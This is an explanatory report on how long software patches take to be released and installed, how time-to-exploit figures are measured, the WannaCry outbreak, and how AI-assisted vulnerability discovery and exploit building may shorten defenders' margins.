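# Patch Delays and the Harm Done by AI-Accelerated Exploitation

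## How a software flaw goes from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. Software makers repair vulnerabilities by publishing patches, which are changes to the program that close the flaw. A patch protects a machine only after a person or an automatic update system installs it, which takes days on some systems and years on others. Attackers can study the patch, work out what it repairs and attack machines that still lack it. Artificial intelligence has made this work faster and cheaper. The amount of harm depends largely on how quickly attackers can do this compared with how quickly patches are installed.

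### The events in the life of a flaw

A vulnerability begins when a programmer makes a mistake, and it may sit unnoticed for years. A researcher, the maker's own staff, a criminal or an intelligence agency may then discover it and must decide what to do with it. Researchers mostly report the flaw privately. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports for decades, divides what follows into phases: an analyst checks the report and ranks it against others, the maker develops and tests a remedy, the public learns of the flaw and the remedy together, and the owners of the affected systems apply the remedy. According to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), practically all coordinated disclosure today gives the maker a fixed period to develop and release a patch before the details come out.

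Patch release is when the maker publishes the fix, and public disclosure is when a description of the flaw becomes available to everyone. The two often happen close together but not at the same time. When the Apache project fixed its James mail server in 2017, the corrected version reached a public package repository on 19 October, the announcement followed late that evening, and the release appeared on GitHub, the code-sharing site, the next morning.

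To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a program or input that turns the vulnerability into access or control. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw, often only by crashing the program. (CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, uses the term more narrowly, for code that would allow exploitation.) Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that a crashing input may give an attacker nothing useful to build on, and that an exploit that works reliably on a test machine may still fail against a well-defended target. Market prices reflect the difference between a crash and a working exploit. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense was reportedly offering $5–7 million for ways into an iPhone that Apple did not know about, and it was paying for exclusive, working access, which a crash does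 not provide.

The first attack on a flaw and mass attacks on it are also separate events. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a 2012 study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. The sample is small and old, but it shows why the date of the first attack is a poor guide to when most of the damage occurs.

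The last step is patch deployment, the installation of a released fix on a particular machine. Each affected machine has its own deployment date. The patch adoption curve plots the share of these machines that have the fix against time since its release.

### Zero-days and n-days

These events do not always come in the order just given. An attacker may discover the flaw first, or a researcher may publish an exploit before the maker has heard of the problem. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) counts the possible orders of six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. Six events can be arranged in 720 orders, but the maker must know of a flaw before fixing it, and the fix must exist before anyone can install it, which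 leaves 120. CERT/CC also assumes that the maker learns of a flaw either before the public does or immediately after, and that a public exploit makes the flaw public, which leaves 70. The paper scores each order by how desirable it is for defenders, from 0, where attacks come first and the fix last, to 12, where every machine has the fix before the public hears of the flaw.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before a patch is available. An n-day, which some papers call a "1-day", is a vulnerability that has a public patch but remains open on machines that have not installed it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, uses "zero-day" more loosely for any flaw without a patch, whether or not anyone has attacked it. A zero-day becomes an n-day when a patch is released. The owner of a machine can then fix the flaw by installing the patch, whereas defending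 against a zero-day requires blunter measures, such as disconnecting the machine.

Most flaws are patched before or at the time they are publicly disclosed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructed 312 cases and found that the fix came before disclosure in 268 (86%) and after it in 19 (6%). It is much harder to establish whether the patch or the attack came first. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gathered public records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 590. After they excluded doubtful dates, the patch came first for 307 and exploitation for 59. This split probably overstates how often the patch came first, because most of the exploitation dates are the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and attackers may have started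 long before.

### CVE numbers and the KEV catalogue

Counting flaws requires a common name for each one. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has supplied these names as CVE numbers, such as CVE-2017-0144. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the non-profit MITRE corporation maintains the list with US government sponsorship. Software makers, open-source projects and research groups can also become numbering authorities and assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope. A CVE number shows that somebody has identified and catalogued a flaw, but doesn't indicate whether anyone has attacked it.

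To find out which flaws attackers have exploited, defenders turn to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that someone has exploited it in the wild, and a clear remedy exists, normally an update from the maker. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept do not count.

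On 3 November 2026 the KEV catalogue held 1,766 entries, equal to about 0.4% of the 418,263 CVE records in the database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used. Adding the other catalogues and reports of attacks in their data brings the share to just under 1%. Both shares are minimums, because unnoticed attacks go unrecorded and CISA chooses KEV entries with the needs of US federal agencies in mind. Still, more than 99% of catalogued flaws have no recorded attack, so a count of new vulnerabilities is a bad proxy for harm.

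A CISA directive of 10 June 2026 also makes KEV status one of four factors that determine how fast federal agencies must act. The others are whether the machine is publicly reachable, whether an attacker could automate every step, and how much control a successful attack would give. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that agencies have three days to patch flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors, and must also check whether an intruder got in before they patched.

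### WannaCry: 59 days from patch to outbreak

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for several flaws in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The worst of them, according to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), could let an attacker run code on a remote machine by sending it specially crafted messages. US-CERT's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), a US government notice dated 16 March, encouraged administrators to install the update. On 17 March NHS Digital, the technology body of England's National Health Service, asked hospital trusts to do the same.

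On 14 April, 31 days after the patch, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, a finished exploit reportedly built by the US National Security Agency. Anyone could now get a tool that had taken specialists to build, for free. NHS Digital repeated its alert on 28 April. On Friday 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak, attackers released WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a computer's files and demands payment) that used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine without a human operator.

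The WannaCry ransomware affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it affected at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not counted as infected but still had disruption, many because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. Five trusts had to divert emergency ambulances. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,000. The toll would have been higher if a security researcher had not triggered a kill-switch that evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking more machines.

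Slow installation was one of two conditions necessary for harm on this scale. Every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. Only a minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. About 5% of the health service's equipment still used XP, including some scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. No one in central government knew how exposed the trusts were, because the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had acted on the alerts.

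The other condition was a freely available exploit. The hospitals' unpatched machines were open to the same attack throughout the month between the patch and the leak, but no comparable outbreak occurred. This half of the argument is weaker, because a capable attacker could have built an exploit by studying the patch. The lack of an outbreak shows only that nobody had yet built one and used it at scale. The people who eventually released WannaCry did not need to build one, because the leak had already made it public.

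The National Audit Office notes that properly managed firewalls would also have kept the infection out of unpatched organisations. Attackers cannot always reach an unpatched machine, so a count of missing patches will overstate the number of machines they can hit.

WannaCry also shows the limits of looking only at the order of events. Leaving aside any earlier secret use of the exploit, that order was fairly favourable: the maker learned of the flaw, the fix was ready, the public learned of the flaw, the exploit leaked, and the attack began. This scores 9 out of 12 on CERT/CC's scale when deployment comes last. But the scale treats deployment as a single event, and the damage depended on how many machines were still unpatched on day 59. Even two days into the outbreak, despite worldwide headlines, only 44% of general practices in England had applied the necessary patches.

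### Where AI enters

AI affects this sequence at three points, the first of which is the discovery of flaws. Pesoli and colleagues collect published figures from early 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of candidate vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and Mozilla attributed to Mythos 271 of the bugs it addressed in Firefox 150, 180 of them in a high-severity class. Attackers can use such a model to find zero-days, and defenders can use it to produce patches, though every patch creates an n-day on each machine that has not yet installed it. Pesoli and colleagues expect the scarce resource to become the human effort needed to check reports, review patches and ship them. Patches then wait to be installed, a delay that the software's maker often does not control.

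AI can also turn a patch or a published advisory into a working exploit. Before AI, this took skilled people. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2017 estimate that it took about three weeks to get from a vulnerability to an exploit. If a model could have built an equivalent of EternalBlue from the March 2017 patch, attackers would not have needed the leak, and the hospitals would have had less time to install the patch. CISA (2026) justified its new deadlines partly by warning that AI may further narrow the time between patch release and exploitation.

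The remaining stage is running the attack. WannaCry needed no operators because its flaw allowed self-spreading code, which most flaws do not. Ordinary intrusions have required people to choose a target, get in and find their way around an unfamiliar network. Murphy and Stone argue that this shortage of skilled labour has protected many organisations that patch slowly, since attacking them was not worth an expert's time, and that AI will remove this protection by making each additional attack cheaper. Their argument is based on incentives and needs checking against counts of actual attacks. If they are right, a slow patcher's past safety is weak evidence that it will stay safe.

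Two questions follow. The first is how much the measured delays in installing patches and the measured time to exploit (the interval before the first known attack) should change forecasts of the harm from AI-enabled attacks. The second is about capability benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score what an AI model can do under test conditions. It asks whether a score for building a working exploit accounts for how many machines are still vulnerable to it.

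## How long patches take to be released and installed

When WannaCry reached England's hospitals in May 2017, Microsoft's patch was already 59 days old, so the delay that mattered was in installing it. With other flaws, even owners who want to patch immediately have to wait for a patch to be released. The two delays need to be measured separately because the software's maker controls the release, while installation, which usually takes much longer, depends on the owners of perhaps millions of machines, each with their own reasons to hurry or hold off.

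### The wait for a patch

Most flaws already have a patch when the public hears of them, as did 86% of the 312 cases described earlier. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a figure of 78%, taken from an empirical study of how long patches take to develop. For the other 22%, it fits a curve in which a patch becomes less likely to appear on any given day as time passes. The share of these late patches still missing t days after disclosure is e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57). By this formula, half of the late patches arrive within about 10 days, and about 8% are still missing after 90 days, which is just under 2% of all flaws that ever get a patch.

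In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They found that fixes were often visible in the projects' public code weeks or months before the flaws were announced. Releasing a fix early protects people who update routinely, but it also lets attackers study the fix before people who wait for a security notice have a reason to update.

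More recent data suggest that this gap has mostly closed, at least for npm packages, the ready-made components from which programmers build JavaScript server software. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,397 flaws in these packages that they could trigger with a working test. They compared the release date of the first patched version with the date of the advisory (the public security notice). Up to 2018, the median patch came out 162 days before its advisory. The median gap was 64 days for advisories published in 2021 and has been between 1 and 5 days since 2023. In 2026, 90% of patches appeared in the 30 days before the advisory, compared with 41% in 2021. In every year, at most 17% of patches with known dates came after the advisory. Afonso and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with researchers and maintainers coordinating their announcements.

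All of these intervals exclude flaws that never get a patch. In the npm data, 44% of advisories had no recorded patch in 2021, compared with 6% in 2026. The recent figures depend heavily on a few large projects. Five packages account for 32% of the 2026 advisories, and one AI agent, OpenClaw, accounts for 56 of them. The study covers only four types of flaw, so its numbers may not apply to operating systems or firewalls.

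A published patch may also fail to work. Afonso and colleagues found patched versions for 947 of the advisories in their collection. They could no longer obtain or install 41 of these versions, and in 94 other cases their exploit still worked against the patched package. In those 94 cases, a user could install the update on the day it was released and still be open to attack.

Shared code can add a further delay, because when two products contain the same faulty component, each maker has to release its own update. Nappa, Johnson, Bilge and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, studied 80 vulnerabilities in code shared by two applications. The two patches for each vulnerability came out a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118. The first patch may show attackers how to attack the other product before its users have a patch to install.

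### The patch adoption curve

The patch adoption curve, F(t), is the share of affected machines patched within t days of release. The share still unpatched is S(t) = 1 − F(t), which statisticians call a survival curve because it shows the share of cases remaining over time. The half-life is the number of days S(t) takes to fall to 50%.

The simplest model assumes that every unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the patch on any given day, however long it has already waited. If that daily rate is β, then

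S(t) = e^(−βt), with a half-life of about 0.69/β.

Lohn and Jackson assume that the share of machines still unpatched decays exponentially at a rate of β = 1/144 per day, which gives a half-life of 100 days. They based that rate on a finding that, for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the affected machines are patched within roughly 100 days. The data did not separate the wait for a patch to be released from the wait for it to be installed, so the true half-life of installation may be a little shorter.

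Suppose 1,000 machines need a patch and the half-life is 10 days. After 10 days 500 remain unpatched, after 30 days 125, and after 90 days only 2. Now suppose that 100 of the machines are hard to patch, such as servers that nobody wants to restart, and have a half-life of 300 days, while the other 900 still have a half-life of 10 days. Then 206 machines remain unpatched after 30 days, 83 after 90 days and 43 after a year. The half-life of the whole group barely reflects this long tail, since it rises only from 10 days to just under 12.

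Comparing the average time to patch with the median gives a rough test for a long tail of machines that are patched very late. If patch times follow an exponential curve, the average is about 1.44 times the median. A much higher ratio means that some machines take far longer to patch than that curve would predict.

### What earlier studies measured

Researchers have drawn such curves for more than twenty years, often by probing servers over the internet. Rescorla (2003), in *Security Holes... Who Cares?*, tracked a set of web servers after serious flaws in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, were announced in July 2002. Two weeks later, more than two thirds of the servers were still vulnerable. Patching then slowed, but it picked up again in September after a worm (a self-spreading program) began to exploit one of the flaws. An exponential curve with a fixed rate cannot represent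 this pattern, because owners responded to the attack as well as to the patch.

Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw, became public in April 2014 amid enormous publicity. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites using encryption were vulnerable at first. Two days after disclosure the share was about 11%, so more than half of the affected sites had already acted, a far faster response than any Rescorla saw. Even so, the share was still 3% almost two months after disclosure.

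Nappa and colleagues studied desktop programs, which can't be detected by scanning from outside. They used records from security software on 8.4 million computers, covering 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs such as browsers and document readers over five years. Patches reached half of a program's users significantly sooner when the program updated automatically. Patching was still slow relative to attackers, with a median of at most 14% of vulnerable computers patched by the time an exploit became available.

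These studies are too old and too different from one another to show whether patching has sped up. Rescorla and Durumeric both studied famous flaws in a single program, and publicity itself prompts owners to patch. The studies are better evidence of how patching is spread over time. In both server studies, much of the patching came in bursts after news of a flaw or an attack.

### Exploited flaws in 2025

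The largest recent measurements cover flaws in the KEV catalogue. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecommunications company Verizon, found that organisations fully remediated only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Remediating a flaw means removing it, usually by patching. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. This edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025.

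The security company Qualys supplied patching records for the report and published a longer analysis of them as an appendix to *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). Qualys sells software that automates patching, so it has an interest in the conclusion that manual patching has failed, but the appendix gives its counts and methods in enough detail to examine. The analysis covers about a billion records over four years. Each record, or instance, is one CVE on one machine, and the count includes instances that were never fixed. The table shows the share of instances still open at intervals after CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue. Each year runs from November to October.

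| Days since KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Patching improved markedly through 2023–24, then fell back to roughly its 2022–23 level. Qualys warns that the first column is unusual because CISA launched the catalogue that year, so organisations were new to it. It attributes the latest setback to a growing workload, since teams closed more instances than ever. That may well be right, but each year's catalogue also contains different flaws on different machines. A year with more flaws in servers and fewer in laptops would look worse even if teams worked as fast as before.

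The latest column fits the exponential curve badly. Interpolating between days 7 and 28 puts the half-life at about 17 days. If the number of open instances had kept halving every 17 days, only about 200 instances out of 527 million would still have been open after a year, but about 47 million were. Between days 7 and 28, the number fell at a rate that would halve it every 22 days. The halving time rose to 82 days between days 28 and 91, and to more than ten months in the second half of the year. In the last twelve weeks, when the open share fell from 9.7% to 9.0%, it was over two years.

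A slower exponential curve fits no better. With Lohn and Jackson's half-life of 100 days, about 8% of instances would remain after a year, close to the measured 9%, but 82% would remain on day 28, when the measured figure was 35%. A model with a single half-life can therefore match the first month or the tail, but not both. The example with two groups of machines comes much closer to what Qualys observed.

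The figures for the tail are somewhat uncertain. CISA adds flaws throughout the year, so those added near the end of a reporting year have been observed for less time, and Qualys says this can make the tail look slightly better than it is. The data also comes from Qualys customers, who pay for a scanner that finds unpatched machines. It leaves out organisations that never scan, which probably patch more slowly.

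The share of instances fixed in the first week has changed least. In all four years, between 58% and 63% of instances were still open on day 7, counting from when a scanner first detected the flaw on a machine instead of from the KEV listing. runZero (2026), another security company, quotes Verizon's suggestion that this might be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for patching, since organisations at their best fix only 30–40% of instances in the first week after detection. The figure is strikingly stable, but comparing it to a physical limit goes too far, because it averages many flaws on many kinds of machine and some flaws are fixed much faster. Tech Edition's *Vulnerability exploitation spikes as Tenable joins Verizon to highlight patching delays* reports that organisations fixed one flaw in Fortinet equipment, known as FortiJump, in two to seven days on average.

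Even so, most instances of known exploited flaws in the Qualys data are still open after seven days, more than twice the three days CISA allows for fixing the most dangerous flaws.

### Why 9, 43 and 87 days can all be the median

The median time to fix a KEV flaw is 9 days according to Qualys, 43 according to Verizon, and 87 according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, which used data from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. All three figures can be correct because they measure different things.

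The nine-day figure runs from when a scanner first detects a flaw on a machine to when the flaw is fixed there, and it covers only instances that were eventually fixed. Counting from the KEV listing instead gives a median of 13 days for the same year, because scanners find some flaws on machines only after CISA has listed them. Including the instances that nobody fixed raises the figure to the 17 days worked out above. These two changes in measurement nearly double the figure, even though the patching is the same.

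An average that leaves out open cases can also make slow patching look like progress. The average time from detection to repair fell from 32.0 days in 2023–24 to 23.6 days in 2024–25, which Qualys presents as a gain in speed. Over the same period, the number of instances still open at the end of observation rose from 10.7 million to 47.1 million. The average does not yet include these instances, and those that owners fix later will raise it.

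Verizon's 43 days measures the time to full resolution, which depends on the slowest machine in the organisation. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw affects 15 machines in one organisation. Each has a 91% chance of eventually getting the patch, which is the share of instances that Qualys recorded as closed in 2024–25. Half of those that get it do so within 9 days. If the machines are independent and their patch times follow the exponential curve, the organisation patches all 15 in only 25% of cases (0.911 to the power of 15). When it does, the median time to patch the last machine is about 40 days.

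These results are close to Verizon's 26% and 43 days, although the example starts from Qualys' much more favourable numbers. The example does not reconstruct Verizon's method, and real machines are not independent, since one administrator often patches many of them together. But it shows that success rates of 91% per machine and 26% per organisation can describe the same patching. It also suggests that the 43 days covers only cases that organisations finished. Because only about a quarter were finished, the median over all cases would be much longer or would not exist yet.

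The 87 days start when Bitsight first detects a flaw from outside the organisation's network. In *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (March 2026), Moody's drew survival curves for flaws at more than 9,000 companies and public bodies whose debt it rates. Half of the KEV flaws had disappeared from Bitsight's view after 87 days, compared with 107 days for flaws not known to be exploited and 59 days for those used in ransomware attacks. The curves include flaws that are still unfixed, which makes the median longer than it would be for fixed flaws alone. They cover only systems that Bitsight can see from the internet, and Bitsight tracks only about 35% of the KEV catalogue, according to Moody's *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026). A flaw can also disappear from view without being patched, if the owner switches off the server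 or puts it behind a firewall.

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026), published in October, describes a new Moody's report with the same medians of 87 and 107 days, based on Bitsight data from February 2026. The article gives disclosure as the start of the three months, but the curves Moody's published in the spring start at first detection. The data cover flaws from the preceding two years, and Moody's cautions that patching times may have changed since. Verizon's data end earlier, in October 2025. None of these figures shows how owners coped with the surge of AI-discovered flaws later in 2026.

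Moody's found that in a typical month of 2025, close to 40% of the organisations had at least one KEV flaw that had been visible for 45 days or more, and over a quarter had one that had been visible for more than a year. The 45-day share was 78% among the tenth of organisations with the most internet-facing systems and 7.2% among the tenth with the fewest. This gap could arise even if large organisations patch each machine as quickly as small ones do, because they have more machines and one forgotten server is enough to put an organisation in the count.

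A high share of old flaws among those still open does not show that a company patches slowly. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 of its customers. Of the serious flaws open on the day of the snapshot, 86% in the United States, 92% in Britain and 97% in the Nordic countries were more than 90 days old. Zorz points out that a few long-unfixed flaws can dominate such a snapshot even where teams fix most flaws quickly. For example, a company that discovered ten flaws every week, fixed nine within the week and never fixed the tenth would have 104 open flaws after two years, and 91 of them (88%) would be more than 90 days old.

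The same article reports that the share of serious findings Detectify's customers resolved within 90 days of detection ranged from 8.3% for public bodies to 46.2% for consumer brands. None of the five sectors reached half, so the half-life was over 90 days in each. That is consistent with the 107 days that Moody's gives for flaws without known attacks.

A forecaster estimating how many machines an attacker can hit on a given day needs a curve that starts at patch release, counts individual machines and keeps the unpatched ones in the total. None of the three medians comes from such a curve. The Qualys table is the closest, but it starts when CISA lists a flaw, which may be long after the patch came out or on the same day. About 12% of the instances in the latest year were closed before the listing. Treating 87 days as the half-life of all machines would greatly overstate how many ordinary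 laptops remain unpatched, while using 9 days would miss most of the machines that stay unpatched longest.

### Differences between kinds of system

Much of the spread in these numbers comes from differences between types of machine. Qualys also examined 52 heavily exploited flaws individually. For flaws on endpoints, meaning laptops, desktops and the programs people run on them, the median time to close was consistently under 14 days, even when a single flaw affected more than 12 million instances. For servers and network equipment, the median was often months. The table shows some of the flaws Qualys lists, along with the ratio of average to median time to close, which would be 1.44 if the times followed an exponential curve.

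| Flaw | Where it sits | Median days | Average days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpoolFool | Windows printing service | 13 | 62 | 4.8 |
| Spring4Shell | Java web applications | 49 | 266 | 5.4 |
| CVE-2022-1388 | F5 network appliances | 82 | 188 | 2.3 |
| CVE-2023-27532 | Veeam backup servers | 116 | 196 | 1.7 |
| CVE-2023-21839 | WebLogic application servers | 125 | 242 | 1.9 |
| Cisco IOS XE | Routers and switches | 232 | 263 | 1.1 |

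The printing flaw and Spring4Shell have the highest ratios because owners fixed most instances fairly soon but left a minority unfixed for many months. The Cisco flaw has a ratio close to 1 because hardly anyone fixed it quickly, so the typical case took nearly as long as the average. Spring4Shell and the Cisco flaw have almost the same average (266 and 263 days), although half of the Spring4Shell cases closed within seven weeks.

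**Browsers and desktop programs.** Modern browsers download their own updates and apply them when the user restarts the program, so the owner has little to decide. Nappa and colleagues found that automatic updates shorten the median time to patch, which supports this design. Programs without automatic updates can be patched slowly even on an ordinary PC. Users of WinRAR, a popular file-compression program, must download new versions themselves. Qualys found that users took an average of 137 days to fix a WinRAR flaw disclosed in 2023, and about 15% of affected systems still lacked the patch after a year.

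Some desktops with managed updates also stay unpatched for months. For Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, Qualys reports that 79% of machines in the average organisation were unpatched a week after disclosure and 57% after two weeks. Of about 400 affected machines, some 65 were still unpatched after three months and 15 after a year. Between the first and second week, the number of unpatched machines was falling at a rate that would halve it every 15 days. From the third month onward, it took more than four months to halve.

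Apple sends iPhone updates directly to owners, but on many Android phones, Google's patch first goes to the manufacturer, which adapts it to each model. Older models may no longer get it. The patch for a single Android flaw can therefore have dozens of release dates, and an adoption curve that starts from Google's date combines the manufacturer's delay in releasing the patch with the owner's delay in installing it. Qualys' endpoint figures don't separate phones from computers, so its 14-day median is weak evidence about phones.

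A server usually supports something other people depend on. Installing a patch may mean restarting the server, and an update can break the applications that run on it. Administrators therefore test patches and wait for an agreed maintenance window. Qualys blames the long median patching times on these windows, limits on downtime and manual updating. Spring4Shell was also difficult to patch because the flaw was in a software component that many companies had built into their own applications, and they first had to find every application that contained it.

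**Network appliances.** Firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways have to be exposed to the internet to work, and restarting one can cut off a whole office. Measured patch times vary widely. FortiJump took a few days to fix. Tech Edition reports that the engineering sector took as little as six days to patch a SonicWall flaw that ransomware groups had used, while consulting firms took 52. The security company Tenable (2025) found that government bodies took an average of 116 days to patch a Cisco firewall flaw that spies exploited in 2024, although US federal civilian agencies had a deadline of seven days. Government was still one of the three fastest sectors. Owners can patch some appliances within a week when they treat the flaw as an emergency, so the kind of device does not determine the delay by itself.

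**Industrial controllers**, the small computers that run pumps, production lines and power equipment, are probably the slowest of all to be patched. The evidence for this is descriptive, as Moody's gives no adoption curve for them. Citing NIST guidance, it says that updates need extensive testing, have to fit around maintenance, may interrupt a physical process and may not exist for older equipment. Moody's also reports that fewer than a third of utilities and oil and gas companies had an old KEV flaw visible from the internet, one of the better results of any sector. But Bitsight can't see controllers on internal networks, so a utility could look well patched from outside while machines in its plants had gone years without an update.

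## How soon flaws are attacked

The danger of slow patching depends on how soon attacks begin. Security companies summarise this as the time to exploit, but their figures differ widely. For flaws from 2018, one published average is 63 days and another is 830. Figures for 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120. Most of the variation comes from differences in what each company chose to measure, which also explain part of the decline in time to exploit that many people now attribute to AI.

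### What starts and stops the clock

For a single flaw,

time to exploit = date of the first known attack − date of disclosure or patch release.

A positive number means defenders had some time to act, and a negative number means attackers were already using the flaw. A figure that covers many flaws depends on which events start and stop the clock and which flaws it includes.

The flaw behind WannaCry shows how much the measured time from patch to attack depends on which event marks the first attack. The outbreak came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Measuring to the flaw's listing in the KEV catalogue, which opened only in November 2021, would give more than four and a half years. If the National Security Agency, which reportedly built the exploit, used it before the patch came out, the true interval is negative.

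Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time to exploitation from the patch's release, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Most other trackers measure it from the publication of the CVE record, because anyone can download that date. The two dates are usually close, but a CVE record can also appear long after the flaw became public. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), written by someone who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, cites the extreme case of a mail-server flaw that became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. Late records make n-days look like zero-days. If a patch is released on day 0, attacks begin on day 10 and the CVE record appears on day 15, the time to exploitation measured from the record is minus 5 days, even though owners had ten days to patch.

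The date used for the first attack causes larger errors. Investigators can sometimes find that date in a victim's records, but many published figures use the day a catalogue listed the flaw. runZero found that ready-made attack tools often appear days, weeks or years before a flaw is listed in CISA's KEV catalogue. CISA added the flaw behind the Conficker worm in May 2026, more than 17 years after the flaw was published, although Conficker was infecting computers around the world by early 2009. A listing date therefore gives only an upper limit on the time to exploit, and that limit is sometimes too high to be useful.

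Time-to-exploit figures cover only flaws known to have been attacked, which are a small minority of all flaws. Trackers group these flaws either by the year of disclosure or by the year someone noticed the attacks, and the two groupings can give very different results from the same records.

### How an average becomes negative

Mandiant's series on mean time to exploitation is the most widely quoted. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, lists the means as 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020–21, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023, about −1 for 2024 and about −7 for 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary, Kutscher (2026) calls the 2025 figure an estimate and takes it to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists.

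The mean combines zero-days, which are always negative on this clock, with n-days, which are positive. Suppose that attackers start using zero-days 20 days before the patch on average, and n-days 40 days after it. With 62 zero-days and 38 n-days, the mean is +2.8 days. With 70 zero-days and 30 n-days, it falls to −2 days, even though neither kind of attack has become faster.

ProjectDiscovery reports that the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023. The 2023 figure is based on 138 exploited flaws, 97 of them zero-days and 41 n-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post by a Google community manager.

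The shift in the mix of n-days and zero-days cannot account for the whole fall from 32 days to 5. That would require attackers to have exploited n-days an average of 241 days after the patch, and zero-days an average of 96 days before it, in both periods. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers exploited 12% of the 2023 n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, and that only two took longer than six months. The average for those n-days was therefore about 120 days at most. In earlier years, at least a quarter of n-days took more than six months. So either attackers began exploiting n-days sooner, or investigators traced attacks on zero-days further back, or both.

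CPO Magazine suggests that better detection may be uncovering attacks that investigators would once have missed. This would affect a mean more than a median. Google counted 127 exploited flaws for 2025. In a set of that size, if two flaws turned out to have been exploited a year earlier than previously thought, the mean would fall by nearly six days, about as much as the drop from −1 to −7.

The number of zero-days did not surge either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If the 90 are comparable with the 127 exploited flaws, zero-days made up 71% of exploited flaws in 2025, almost the same as in 2023. The mean fell by 12 days between those years, so a change in the share of zero-days is unlikely to explain the latest part of the decline.

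The 70% figure is a share of flaws, not attacks, so it does not establish ProjectDiscovery's conclusion that most real-world exploitation strikes flaws that nobody could have patched in time. One flaw may lead to a few attacks or millions, and time to exploit is based only on the first known victim anywhere. Attacks usually multiply after disclosure, as in the 2012 study described earlier, and a patch protects against all the later ones.

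Two of the most heavily exploited zero-days of 2025 drew new groups of attackers after they were patched. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patch and three more did so after it, one of which installed ransomware. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups began using a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver software only after SAP had patched it. Owners who installed either patch promptly were too late to stop the earliest attackers but in time to stop the later ones.

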